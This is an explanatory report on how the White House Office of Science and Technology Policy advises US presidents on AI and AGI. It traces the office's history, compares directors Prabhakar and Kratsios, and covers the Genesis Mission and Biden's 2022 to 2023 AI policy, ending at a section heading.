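# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a source of AI advice to US presidents

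## What the office is and how its advice reaches a president

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small agency inside the Executive Office of the President, the staffs that work directly for a US president. Congress created it in 1976 to give presidents scientific and technical advice. Its director is often also the president's personal science adviser, and the office helps set the federal research budget and coordinate science policy across departments. AI is among its stated priorities, along with quantum computing and biotechnology, as the House Science Committee noted in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Its advice on AI competes with what presidents hear from political aides, cabinet secretaries and the heads of AI companies.

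Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, so two experts who give different dates for AGI may just mean different things by it. A feasibility judgment is a reasoned view on whether anyone can build AGI, by when, and who is likely to do it. A president whose rival has a large AI programme must decide how much money, electricity and diplomatic effort to commit, and the sensible amount depends heavily on whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Without a feasibility judgment from people who understand the technology, the president can do little more than react to what the rival spends and announces.

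### Why Congress put the advice into law

The post of science adviser grew out of US competition with the Soviet Union. As Pielke and Klein (2009) recount in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President*, President Eisenhower said in 1957 that he had given no thought to putting a scientist in a White House policy job. Then the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, and within weeks Eisenhower had a science adviser, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose training was in management. In 1962, President Kennedy added a staff, the Office of Science and Technology.

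President Nixon closed that office on 1 July 1973. In the message that accompanies *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973) in the United States Code, he gave managerial reasons: the departments now had their own research expertise, and the president's staff had grown too large. The office's functions went to the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. Nixon planned to ask the director to serve as science adviser too. The president would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology.

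Vice President Nelson Rockefeller gave President Ford a blunter explanation in a memo of 3 March 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file *Science and Technology Policy, Office of (2)* (1975). He wrote that the old office had become a "special pleader" for scientists and often a critic of the president it was supposed to serve. He also complained that its staff had never fitted into the White House's policymaking process, which made its recommendations hard to combine with other advice. Leading scientists wanted an office back and, by Rockefeller's account, now accepted that it should advise the president and stay out of public advocacy.

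Rockefeller set out three designs. A council of three advisers would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a year, an office under one director would cost $1 million to $1.5 million, and a lone adviser with a few assistants would cost no more than $200,000. Ford could have appointed the lone adviser on his own authority, but the office needed an act of Congress. Rockefeller listed as a drawback that abolishing the office would require another act.

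The House science committee had already opened its own inquiry in July 1973, the month the old office shut, according to its chairman's letter in the Ford Library's file *Science (1)* (1974). Ford proposed a bill in June 1975 and signed the final version on 11 May 1976. In a White House *Statement by the President* (1976), he described the new office as the law's key provision.

In the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*, the U.S. Congress declared that presidents should have "independent, expert judgment" available within their own staff. The director's main function is to advise on the scientific and technological side of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. Other duties include helping with the research budget and reviewing federal programmes. The duty closest to judging feasibility is to gather "timely and authoritative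 information" on important trends in science and technology, "both current and prospective", and to work out whether they are likely to affect national goals. Rockefeller's list of functions had included something similar, an "early warning" service with some longer-range forecasting. A director who tells the president when AGI might arrive is therefore doing the job Congress described, although the president has no duty to ask for that advice or listen to it.

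### One person, two jobs

The OSTP director and the president's science adviser are separate jobs, though one person often does both. The director runs an agency that Congress funds, is nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and is expected to testify before Congress. The science adviser belongs to the president's personal staff and has the title Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which the president may give to the director, to someone else, or to nobody. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), the title requires no Senate vote, allows the holder to advise the president confidentially, and may bring more status and access.

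Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's second confirmed director, held both posts and a seat in the cabinet. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's current director, also holds both posts. The directors under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term held only the agency post. The two jobs also conflict when Congress seeks testimony. The executive branch has asserted that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to testify, though several committees and the only court to address the question directly have rejected that view.

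People who have held the title say it gives less access to the president than one might expect. Pielke and Klein interviewed seven science advisers who had served presidents from Johnson to George W. Bush, and drew on the memoir of an eighth, Allan Bromley. Bromley, who served the elder Bush, and both of President Clinton's advisers, John Gibbons and Neal Lane, had the title but considered themselves outside the inner circle. Lane sometimes saw Clinton once a week and sometimes went three weeks without seeing him. When they met, it was usually because a speech or an interview touched on science. Aides who had worked on the campaign saw Clinton far more often. Bromley suspected that colleagues kept their distance because Congress could call the director of OSTP to testify. If he was right, the law that protects the office also makes its director riskier to confide in. These are the recollections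 of a few people, all from before the current AI boom, but advisers to presidents of both parties describe much the same position.

### From an agency expert to the Oval Office

OSTP is too small to tell a president's staff, without outside help, whether a Chinese laboratory could build AGI within five years. It had 24 funded posts in fiscal year 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, on a budget of just under $8 million, according to the House Science Committee. Most of the people who could help answer the question work elsewhere, as engineers who test models at the Commerce Department, intelligence analysts, university researchers or company scientists.

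The office fills the gap by borrowing staff. Some are "detailees", civil servants whose home agencies keep paying them. Others come on temporary assignment from universities and nonprofits, and scientific societies or foundations often pay for one-year fellows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), the office had 71 people in February 2020, of whom 43 were borrowed in these ways and only 4 were political staff. A staff list from October 2022 has 136 names, compared with 26 funded posts in the fiscal year that had just ended.

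Borrowing staff brings in people who know the current state of a fast-moving field, but it also raises the question of who pays them. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute that followed a Politico report about Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Politico reported that Schmidt had given money to a nonprofit that supported the salaries of Biden administration officials, at least two of whom had worked at OSTP. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since such staff might shape policy in areas where Schmidt had investments. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, denied any undue influence and pointed out that 20 other organisations or initiatives had paid into the same fund. Neither side's argument depends on anyone having slanted advice, but company money can support the people who prepare AI advice well before a company's chief executive meets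 the president.

OSTP staff next have to turn scattered knowledge into something the government can use. They do this partly through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, and PCAST, the president's council of mostly outside science advisers. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of the National Science and Technology Council's committees. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, also does analysis for the office. Each participant can improve the answer but can also soften it. If one expert says "probably by 2030" and another says "not with present methods", a text both are willing to sign will probably be vaguer than either statement.

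Then the director decides whether the president needs to hear it. Gibbons told Pielke and Klein that the first part of the job was to be the president's eyes and ears, which included not bothering Clinton with things he did not need to know. That rule is reasonable, but it gives one appointee a great deal of discretion over whether to pass on a forecast that may look speculative. According to the Congressional Research Service, some directors have stressed bringing scientists' views into the White House, and others explaining the White House's views to scientists.

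Before a paper reaches the president, other White House offices normally get to comment on it, a process called clearance. Vice President Rockefeller's memo on science advice went through clearance in 1975. On 5 March, Ford's staff sent a revised copy to Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the White House staff, and to the budget director, the White House counsel and a presidential counsellor. They had until Friday morning, two days later, to respond, so that Ford could receive a "summary report". A forecast from an OSTP analyst is unlikely to get less scrutiny than a vice president's memo did. Today the staff secretary usually manages clearance, and the National Security Council would want to comment on a question about China.

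Advice can easily lose a caveat or a whole paragraph during clearance. Skipping clearance can also make the advice less influential. Rockefeller gave the old office's failure to fit into White House procedure as one reason its advice had stopped mattering.

Advice may reach a president as a decision memo, a conversation or a few lines in a briefing before a speech. *H.R. 10230* (Cannon, 1976), the memo that put the OSTP bill before Ford, has "ACTION" and the last day for a decision at the top. Some advice is public from the start. In July 2026 Kratsios published a report to Trump on the future of American research and a memo on research priorities that he signed with the budget director, Russ Vought. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying it out, according to the University of Washington's notice *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026).

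Joint budget memos of this kind are the office's most regular product. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget collect the agencies' suggestions and issue a list of priorities. The agencies then write their budgets and send them to the budget office. OSTP reviews the budgets only after that, and advises during the negotiations that follow. The president, the budget director and the cabinet make the final choices. Pielke and Klein conclude from their interviews that the modern science adviser mainly coordinates budgets and programmes and rarely takes part in wider White House decisions. They attribute this partly to the spread of expertise. About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, and about 8,000 sat on its advisory committees by 2003.

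### Where advice stops, and where it changes

Pielke and Klein collected cases of advice being blocked, undermined or altered at nearly every point on this route. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, an adviser to Eisenhower with no scientific training, kept the views of leading government scientists from reaching the president and asked the FBI to investigate two of them. Under George H. W. Bush, other White House officials undercut a proposal that the president address global population growth. In the same administration, someone edited a NASA scientist's testimony to Congress.

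The case most like AGI comes from the Carter years, because it concerned whether the country could reach a technological goal by a given date. Carter's political staff wanted a national commitment to draw 20% of US energy from renewable sources by 2000. They pressed the science adviser, Frank Press, to endorse the goal because they feared Carter might otherwise reject it. Press and his staff judged it unachievable and declined, but Carter adopted it anyway. Press later wrote that on this and several other occasions, the president agreed with the technical evaluation but took another course for political reasons, which Press thought was reasonable. The advice reached Carter but did not determine his decision, so a president's AI policy may not show what the scientists advised.

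Politics can shape the office's advice before it reaches the president. The director is a political appointee, whom the president picks and can dismiss. George Keyworth, President Reagan's adviser, told Pielke and Klein that he was a "single-issue Science Advisor" who worked on Reagan's missile defence programme and left the rest of the office's business to others. Edward David, President Nixon's adviser, saved the last two Apollo missions. His scientific argument was that the country had already paid for nearly everything except the fuel, and his political argument was that Apollo 17 could fly in December 1972, after the election, when an accident could no longer lose Nixon votes. Donald Hornig, President Johnson's adviser, could not remember ever having to arbitrate a purely scientific question.

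### The vacancy of 2017 to 2019

A president can also leave the post empty. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, left office in January 2017. Scientists were then anxiously awaiting Trump's choice, according to *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* in Physics Today. Trump went without a confirmed director for about two years, and the office's funded staff fell to 19 in 2018, the lowest figure in a Congressional Research Service series that begins in 1993.

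Holdren told WCAI, a public radio station in Massachusetts, that abolishing the office would be difficult because it would take another law. That is true, but the 1976 act cannot make a president nominate a director. The office's routine work continued during the vacancy. OSTP and the budget office issued their joint memo on research priorities as usual on 31 July 2018, which shows that the budget process can run for a long time without a science adviser. The vacancy doesn't prove that technical advice failed to reach Trump, because he had technology aides during that term, including Kratsios.

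### What the public can see

OSTP is an agency, so anyone may request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, though officials can withhold internal deliberations that came before a decision. The wait can be long. The *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (Wallace, 2026) lists 239 requests in fiscal year 2025 and a backlog equal to 120% of that number, or roughly 287, which was 91 more than a year earlier. Two full-time employees handle the requests, along with a lawyer who spends much of their time on them. PCAST's work is much easier to follow because it comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings and public papers.

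The records of presidents and their personal advisers stay closed the longest. They belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. According to the California broadcaster KION, nobody can request them until at least five years after the president leaves office, and a president may restrict confidential advice for up to twelve. Biden's papers will therefore open to requests in January 2030 at the earliest, and those of Trump's second term, if it runs its full length, in January 2034. A director with both titles is subject to both sets of records rules, and whether a memo counts as an agency record or a presidential one can depend on which job the director was doing at the time.

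Even those dates are now less certain. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and told the president that he "need not further comply", as the Congressional Research Service reports in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, a legal analysis in Just Security, countered that presidents had traditionally complied without serious objection. A White House spokesperson promised a "rigorous records retention program", according to NOTUS in *Justice Department Says the Presidential Records Act Is Unconstitutional*. On 20 May 2026 Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep complying with the act, Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

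The evidence now available on the AI advice given to Biden and Trump consists mostly of published reports, testimony, speeches, interviews and what officials have told reporters. The memos and conversations in which a director might have told the president when to expect AGI are the least likely to become public. So if no public document shows a science adviser giving the president a date for AGI, that is only weak evidence that no adviser did.

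## Arati Prabhakar and Michael Kratsios compared as directors

Arati Prabhakar ran two federal research agencies before she became director of OSTP in 2022. Michael Kratsios, who took over in March 2025, had been chief of staff at an investment firm, a technology official in Trump's first term and an executive at an AI company. Some people argue that a director without scientific training brings less scientific judgment to the president. Others reply that presidents listen to people they trust, and that a director who knows the AI industry is more useful than one with a doctorate. Both views are partly right. Comparing only these two directors can't settle the disagreement, since they served presidents with very different aims, but earlier science advisers provide more cases.

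### Their careers

Prabhakar has a degree in electrical engineering from Texas Tech University, according to Ballotpedia's *Arati Prabhakar*. She had previously led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, as Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Biden called her an "engineer and applied physicist" when he nominated her, according to PIO TV's *Indian PIO is head of US science and technology*, and she became the first woman the Senate confirmed for the post.

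She had also led the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for military research that may well fail. That is probably the best preparation for judging whether AGI is feasible, because a DARPA director regularly has to decide whether to believe ambitious people who promise a new technology by a certain date.

Kratsios described his career in a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. He graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and a thesis on economics and voting in Greece. He then worked in finance and became chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm. He joined the Trump White House in 2017 and became the government's chief technology officer in 2019. In 2020 and 2021 he was also the Pentagon's acting research chief, in charge of a $60 billion budget. He spent the next four years as a managing director at Scale AI, which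 supplies AI developers with training data and reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion while he was there.

The committee also asked Kratsios for his publications, and he listed his thesis and 14 articles and web posts on subjects such as drones, 5G networks, China and AI, but no scientific papers. He cited as qualifications his work on the National AI Initiative Act, a doubling of federal money for AI and quantum research, and his time at Scale AI. He argued that he was well placed to "bridge the gap between government and industry" because private companies were doing much of the innovation in AI. His experience shows he could be a good go-between, but not that he could tell when a company's forecast was wrong.

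### Votes, rank and access

The Senate confirmed Prabhakar, a trained engineer, by a narrower margin than Kratsios. She won by 56 votes to 40 in September 2022, seven months after her predecessor, Eric Lander, resigned amid reports that he had bullied his staff. Kratsios won by 74 to 25, with 20 Democrats and an independent joining the Republicans (Zhang, 2025, *Senate Confirms Leaders for NIH and OSTP*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had worried that he might support deep cuts at agencies such as the National Science Foundation, but she voted for him, saying she believed he was committed to quantum research and to investments under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research.

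Both directors have held the title of Assistant to the President. Prabhakar also sat in the cabinet because Biden had raised OSTP to cabinet level in 2021, according to Nextgov's *Senate Confirms New White House Science and Tech Advisor in Historic Vote* (2022). In July 2026, the House Science Committee listed two titles for Kratsios but no cabinet seat.

It is harder to tell how often either director saw the president. Evans (2025), in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy provides in-house science advice*, argued that the assistant title "indicates direct access". It may, but Neal Lane's long gaps between meetings with Clinton suggest that the title doesn't guarantee much access. The clearest public evidence is of formal contact. A photograph in Evans's article shows Biden at a table with Prabhakar and other members of PCAST. Trump wrote Kratsios a public letter the day after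 his confirmation, and Kratsios answered it with a report in July 2026.

Kratsios has also had to share responsibility for AI. When the Senate confirmed him, Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025) predicted that he would work closely with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Prabhakar had a higher formal rank than Kratsios, but that doesn't show which director had more of the president's attention.

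### Staff and money

The office's budget has barely changed from Prabhakar to Kratsios. Evans put it at $8 million in January 2025, and the administration's 2027 request would keep it there. The office expected 42 funded posts in Prabhakar's first fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with the 33 estimated under Kratsios.

The total number of people, including staff on loan, is harder to compare. The list of 136 names from Prabhakar's time dates from four weeks after her confirmation, so she must have inherited most of them. The budget figures for Kratsios's office leave out staff on loan. They also count posts and don't record expertise, so they can't show how many AI specialists either director had.

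Congress allows the office four Senate-confirmed associate directors, one of whom can be the chief technology officer. As of July 2023, Biden had nominated nobody for these posts, and deputies who didn't need Senate approval led the office's teams. In May 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president, urged Biden to appoint a chief technology officer immediately so that someone would lead AI policy across the government.

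Under Kratsios, the Senate has confirmed Ethan Klein to the associate director's seat that Kratsios once held, according to Congress.wiki's *Ethan Klein to Be Associate Director*. The Congressional Research Service notes that Senate-confirmed officials sometimes have more authority when dealing with other agencies. Trump also chose Lynne Parker, who has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, as counsellor to the director, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. Kratsios isn't a computer scientist, but the plan from the start was for one to advise him.

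| | Prabhakar | Kratsios |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineering and applied physics | Politics |
| Earlier posts | Head of NIST and of DARPA | Thiel Capital, US chief technology officer, acting Pentagon research chief, Scale AI |
| Senate vote | 56 to 40 | 74 to 25 |
| Assistant to the President | Yes | Yes |
| Cabinet seat | Yes | None listed |
| Funded posts | 42 (estimate, fiscal year 2023) | 33 (estimate, fiscal year 2026) |
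| Senior technology staff | No chief technology officer nominated by July 2023 | A confirmed associate director, and a computer scientist chosen as counsellor |
| Annual budget | About $8 million | About $8 million |

### What each office worked on

Prabhakar's office had six teams, covering climate, energy, health, national security, technology, and "science and society", so it had to divide its attention between AI and many other subjects. Evans credits Biden's science advisers as a group with important policies on semiconductors, public access to research, and AI. The best-known result on AI was Biden's 2023 executive order. In July 2024 the office also issued guidelines on protecting research from foreign interference, for institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money.

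Kratsios has made AI much more central to the office's work. Under him, it led work on the July 2025 AI Action Plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to the House Science Committee. Its other work includes telling agencies how to apply Trump's order on "gold standard science", which requires federal research to be reproducible and open about error. Its recent releases on the White House website cover technology agreements with Sweden and Finland and a G20 meeting on innovation.

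### The Genesis Mission

Kratsios's largest AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order required the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data in a single platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Energy Department, directs the mission. Kratsios, as science adviser, coordinates the other agencies, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

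Early funding was fairly small. A July 2025 law had already provided $150 million to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI. The department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 and invited applications for another $293 million in March 2026, according to GovCon Wire. A $1 billion partnership with Japan followed in June.

On 22 July 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). FedScoop (2026) counted 20 agencies. The Energy Department chose 278 projects the same day. The White House also listed 18 research challenges. In one, health agencies will provide data on childhood cancers so that Energy Department supercomputers can train models on hundreds of rare subtypes. In another, NASA will use AI to search more than 150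 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

The White House didn't say how much of the $5 billion each agency would contribute or how much of the money was new. Kratsios told Congress that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so some of the total may be money they would have spent on science anyway.

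Genesis treats AI as a tool for other sciences, and none of its 18 challenges involves forecasting how far AI itself will advance. It could still produce useful evidence on that question, because one challenge is to build laboratories in which AI and robots run experiments on their own. If these systems begin to choose good experiments and interpret the results without much help, they will have shown an ability that most definitions of AGI require. It would also be useful to learn that they still need human scientists to step in. Kratsios would be well placed to hear about either result early and tell the president.

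### The July 2026 report

In a public letter in March 2025, Trump asked Kratsios how the United States could stay ahead in technologies such as AI, how it could free researchers from administrative work, and how scientific progress could benefit all Americans. He didn't ask how capable AI would become, or when.

Kratsios responded with *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), which is about 70 pages long, plus notes and a budget memo. He modeled it on *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, argued for federal support of basic research. The imitation included an attempt to match its font, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP vision for science is a golden age for corporations*.

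Kratsios argues that federal research money is too tied to established institutions, and that review panels favour safe ideas because they decide by consensus. He proposes "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion an ambitious proposal, along with faster grants, prizes and longer funding for promising individuals. Kratsios, whose degree is in politics, also has a good scientific idea, which is for each science agency to have a unit that runs controlled experiments on its own grant methods.

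On AI, the report is meant to prepare research institutions for a technology that Kratsios says will "radically transform" how people do science. He argues that old institutions will slow down even the most capable models, and that someone will still have to build the instruments and prototypes. His advice assumes a great deal of progress in AI, but it is about adapting to that progress and doesn't depend on a date for AGI.

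The report also shows how a caveat can disappear before advice reaches a president. In the summary, Kratsios writes that despite large increases in biomedical funding, the rate of significant breakthroughs "appears to have slowed". In the covering letter to Trump, which a busy president is more likely to read, he says that "scientific productivity has slowed", without "appears" or any mention of biomedicine. The change is small, and a trained scientist might have made it too, but dropping caveats like these would matter a lot in a letter about AGI.

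Kratsios told the president as a fact that science had slowed, but informed people disagree about whether it has. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence relatively weak. Donovan also argued that any slowdown happened while private money grew to three quarters of all American research and development spending, so a larger role for industry isn't an obvious cure. Kratsios's own figures show similar growth. But companies mostly pay for work that suits their business, as Donovan also says, and their spending totals don't show much about basic discovery.

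### The hearing on research cuts

Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee on the same morning as the announcement about Genesis, a $5 billion programme. The hearing was about a budget request that would cut the NSF from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion. The NSF expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. The request would also cut NIST, Prabhakar's former agency, by more than half, although about two thirds of that reduction came from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added the year before.

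Members divided along party lines, according to ChinaTechNews's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Republicans presented Genesis as essential to staying ahead of China, and Kratsios called it "the crown jewel of American AI for science". Kovac reported that when Kratsios was asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he wasn't aware of the details. That is a weak answer from an official who helps set research priorities, although he doesn't run the NSF, which is an independent agency.

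Lawmakers also asked about a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, had objected. Kratsios defended the change by saying that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking work, and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. His defence doesn't explain why an appointee would be better than a scientist at recognising an original idea. The golden ticket in his own report is a better answer, since it leaves the decision with a reviewer.

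Cantwell's worry from the confirmation hearing turned out to be reasonable. Sixteen months after she voted for Kratsios, he was defending a budget that would cut the NSF by more than half. This doesn't prove that he gave Trump bad advice. Evans points out that the science adviser is often the only person in the White House arguing against cuts to research, and does so out of public view. Kratsios may have argued for more money and lost, or he may have agreed with the cuts. We can't tell which from his testimony, because a director who wants to keep the job would defend the president's budget either way.

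### Does the director need scientific training?

Critics of Kratsios usually object that he broke with tradition. Evans wrote that all advisers before him had been trained scientists. According to Physics Today's *A new member of the science adviser fraternity*, which appeared before Biden took office, every adviser up to then had trained in the physical sciences or engineering.

James Killian, Eisenhower's adviser, was trained in management and fits this pattern poorly, yet he was one of the most successful advisers. Evans says Eisenhower's science committee, which worked with Killian, helped create NASA. Its members included the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, who both later served as science adviser. Killian could rely on them for scientific judgment and concentrate on getting it to Eisenhower.

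How much a director's background helps also depends on the subject. In 2018, when Kratsios was in effect running the office during the vacancy, Scientific American's *Trump’s Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree* described an administration facing a severe flu outbreak, lead in drinking water and record-breaking disasters. His background was little help with any of those, but it is much more relevant to AI. A doctorate in applied physics doesn't make anyone an expert on AI either, so Prabhakar, like Kratsios, would have had to ask computer scientists about AGI, though she had more practice questioning researchers about what they could deliver.

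A director can do without a science degree only if well-qualified people are nearby and free to disagree. Parker's appointment was a good sign, but in April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, and their seats were still empty in July. The NSF is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, and its budget request would cut spending on AI research along with its other priorities. University researchers are some of the few people who understand frontier AI and don't work for the companies that build it. If there are fewer of them, any director will find it harder to get independent advice, especially one without technical training.

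### Does closeness matter more than a doctorate?

Kratsios's supporters had a reasonable case. Experts on science policy told the New York Times that his experience in government and industry made him attractive, according to SEJ's *Why Trump Picked a Science Adviser Who Isn’t a Scientist*. The timing also helped. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate* (2025) appeared in the week that a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent shares in the chipmaker Nvidia down 17%. A president then needs someone who can quickly explain what a Chinese company has done and whether it changes the AI race. A former Scale AI executive might well do that better than a distinguished physicist who had never worked with AI developers.

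Earlier advisers also stressed that they had to earn the president's trust, according to recollections published in Physics Today. Their scientific credentials did not earn it for them. John Gibbons considered himself outside the Clinton White House's inner circle even though Vice President Gore had recruited him. Kelvin Droegemeier, the meteorologist who became director in Trump's first term, had better scientific credentials than Kratsios but did not hold the title of assistant to the president, AIP noted.

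But advisers who weren't close to the president still got things done. Evans credits Gibbons and Lane with promoting early electric vehicles and nanotechnology. Allan Bromley produced the country's first national technology policy under George H. W. Bush. These were long programmes that an adviser could advance through budgets and committees. Access to the president matters far more for advice about AGI, because a president may have to respond to a rival's breakthrough within days.

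Closeness to the president also doesn't improve the advice itself. Lewis Strauss used his closeness to Eisenhower to shut scientists out. Frank Press, by contrast, gave Carter a technical judgment that the White House didn't want, and a director who owes the job mainly to the president's trust has more to lose by doing the same.

Knowledge of the industry has a similar weakness. At Scale AI, Kratsios probably learned things about AI developers' plans that no university scientist knew. But the company did better when its customers believed that more data would produce much more capable models. An executive can hold that belief honestly and still be wrong. Trump can also hear about the industry's plans from its chief executives whenever he likes, but it is much harder for him to find someone who can check what they tell him and has no stake in the answer.

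## The office's part in Biden's AI decisions, 2022 to 2025

OSTP wrote the first of President Biden's four main AI policies, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and issued it in October 2022. It had less control over the other three: AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. By then the White House chief of staff's office was steering most AI policy. The National Security Council (NSC), the staff who coordinate defence and foreign policy for the president, handled the security side. Prabhakar was still one of the people Biden asked about AI, and she showed him ChatGPT.

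### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint set out goals for preventing harm from AI, with guidelines on protecting personal data and limiting surveillance. It had no means of enforcement and was meant as a call to action, according to Fortune (2023). OSTP published it within weeks of Prabhakar's confirmation, so her predecessors and their staff must have done nearly all the work. One of them was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI researcher at Brown University, who left the office that summer.

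The Blueprint had no legal force, but the White House used it. Biden cited it in April 2023 when he met PCAST to discuss AI (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) then required the budget office to draw on it when setting minimum safeguards for federal agencies, such as checking their AI systems for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human.

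But the Blueprint came out before ChatGPT and dealt mostly with harms that automated systems were already causing. In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond wrote that several people who had advised the White House said they had worried at the time that the administration was paying too little attention to AI. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee told CNN that ChatGPT had been a "wake-up call" inside the government.

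### What Biden saw

*Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024) reports that Biden first saw ChatGPT in 2023. WIRED's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar* dates the demonstration to March, while CNN dates it to early April. OpenAI had released the chatbot to the public at least three months before either date.

Prabhakar brought a laptop into the Oval Office. Biden had recently joked with Bruce Springsteen that a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware gave Delaware a claim to the singer, so an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise the ruling as a Springsteen song. They also had it explain the lawsuit as if to a first grader and write a legal brief, Quartz reported. Biden then saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, sitting behind the Oval Office desk.

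Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Bruce Reed, his deputy, also attended. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding everyone that AI should be a top priority. The demonstration probably added to Biden's interest in AI more than it created it. According to Diamond, the West Wing had known for weeks that AI was a priority, although WIRED's account makes the demonstration sound like the start of Biden's AI policy.

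Biden later saw fake images of himself and heard about software that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", in a story that Fortune (2023) carried. The fakes led Biden to give priority to labelling and watermarking AI-made content. Biden and Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave the president plenty more to worry about.

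Showing a busy president a new technology is a good way to get his attention, but he learns little from it about where the technology is going. Hearing a cloned voice can help him see how a criminal might use one, but neither that nor reading Springsteen lyrics would help him judge whether AGI is five years away or fifty. For that, Biden would have needed to see how quickly models had been improving and hear why researchers expected the improvement to continue or stop. Prabhakar may well have told him this in private, but the published accounts of the demonstration are about songs, images and voices.

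Biden also heard from scientists in other ways. PCAST and the cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings before the order. A Nobel-winning physicist told him how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model hundred-year floods. In June 2023, he met AI experts and academics in San Francisco to get a view from outside the industry. When he met civil society advocates there, he told them to take as long as they needed. O'Brien (2023) described Prabhakar as "one expert he turns to" when he had questions about AI, which suggests that Biden consulted her regularly but also consulted others.

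### The meetings with company chiefs

In May 2023, Vice President Harris and senior officials met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Biden dropped in and told the executives their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI the following month, told Haddad (2024), the host of a Washington podcast on AI, that Biden and Harris had called the companies in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. He said White House staff then worked on the commitments with the companies, which returned in July to announce them.

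The companies agreed to have independent teams look for flaws in their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. The tests would cover security threats as well as bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to publish reports on their models, protect the models from theft and misuse, and work on watermarks for AI-made content. Fifteen companies had signed up by June 2024.

OSTP's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. O'Brien reported that Prabhakar was helping to guide an approach that relied partly on cooperation from companies such as Google and Microsoft, but Buchanan attributes no particular task to her office.

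The company chiefs mattered to the White House because they knew things nobody in government did. Buchanan pointed out that the private sector had invented modern AI, whereas the government had paid for nuclear weapons and the space programme. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and has warned about the technology's dangers, also visited the White House to discuss AI's risks and benefits. Buchanan told Haddad, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything," and those gaps seriously limit any forecast. Under the commitments, companies reported on a model when they released it, which is too late to warn a president about it.

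### Who wrote Executive Order 14110

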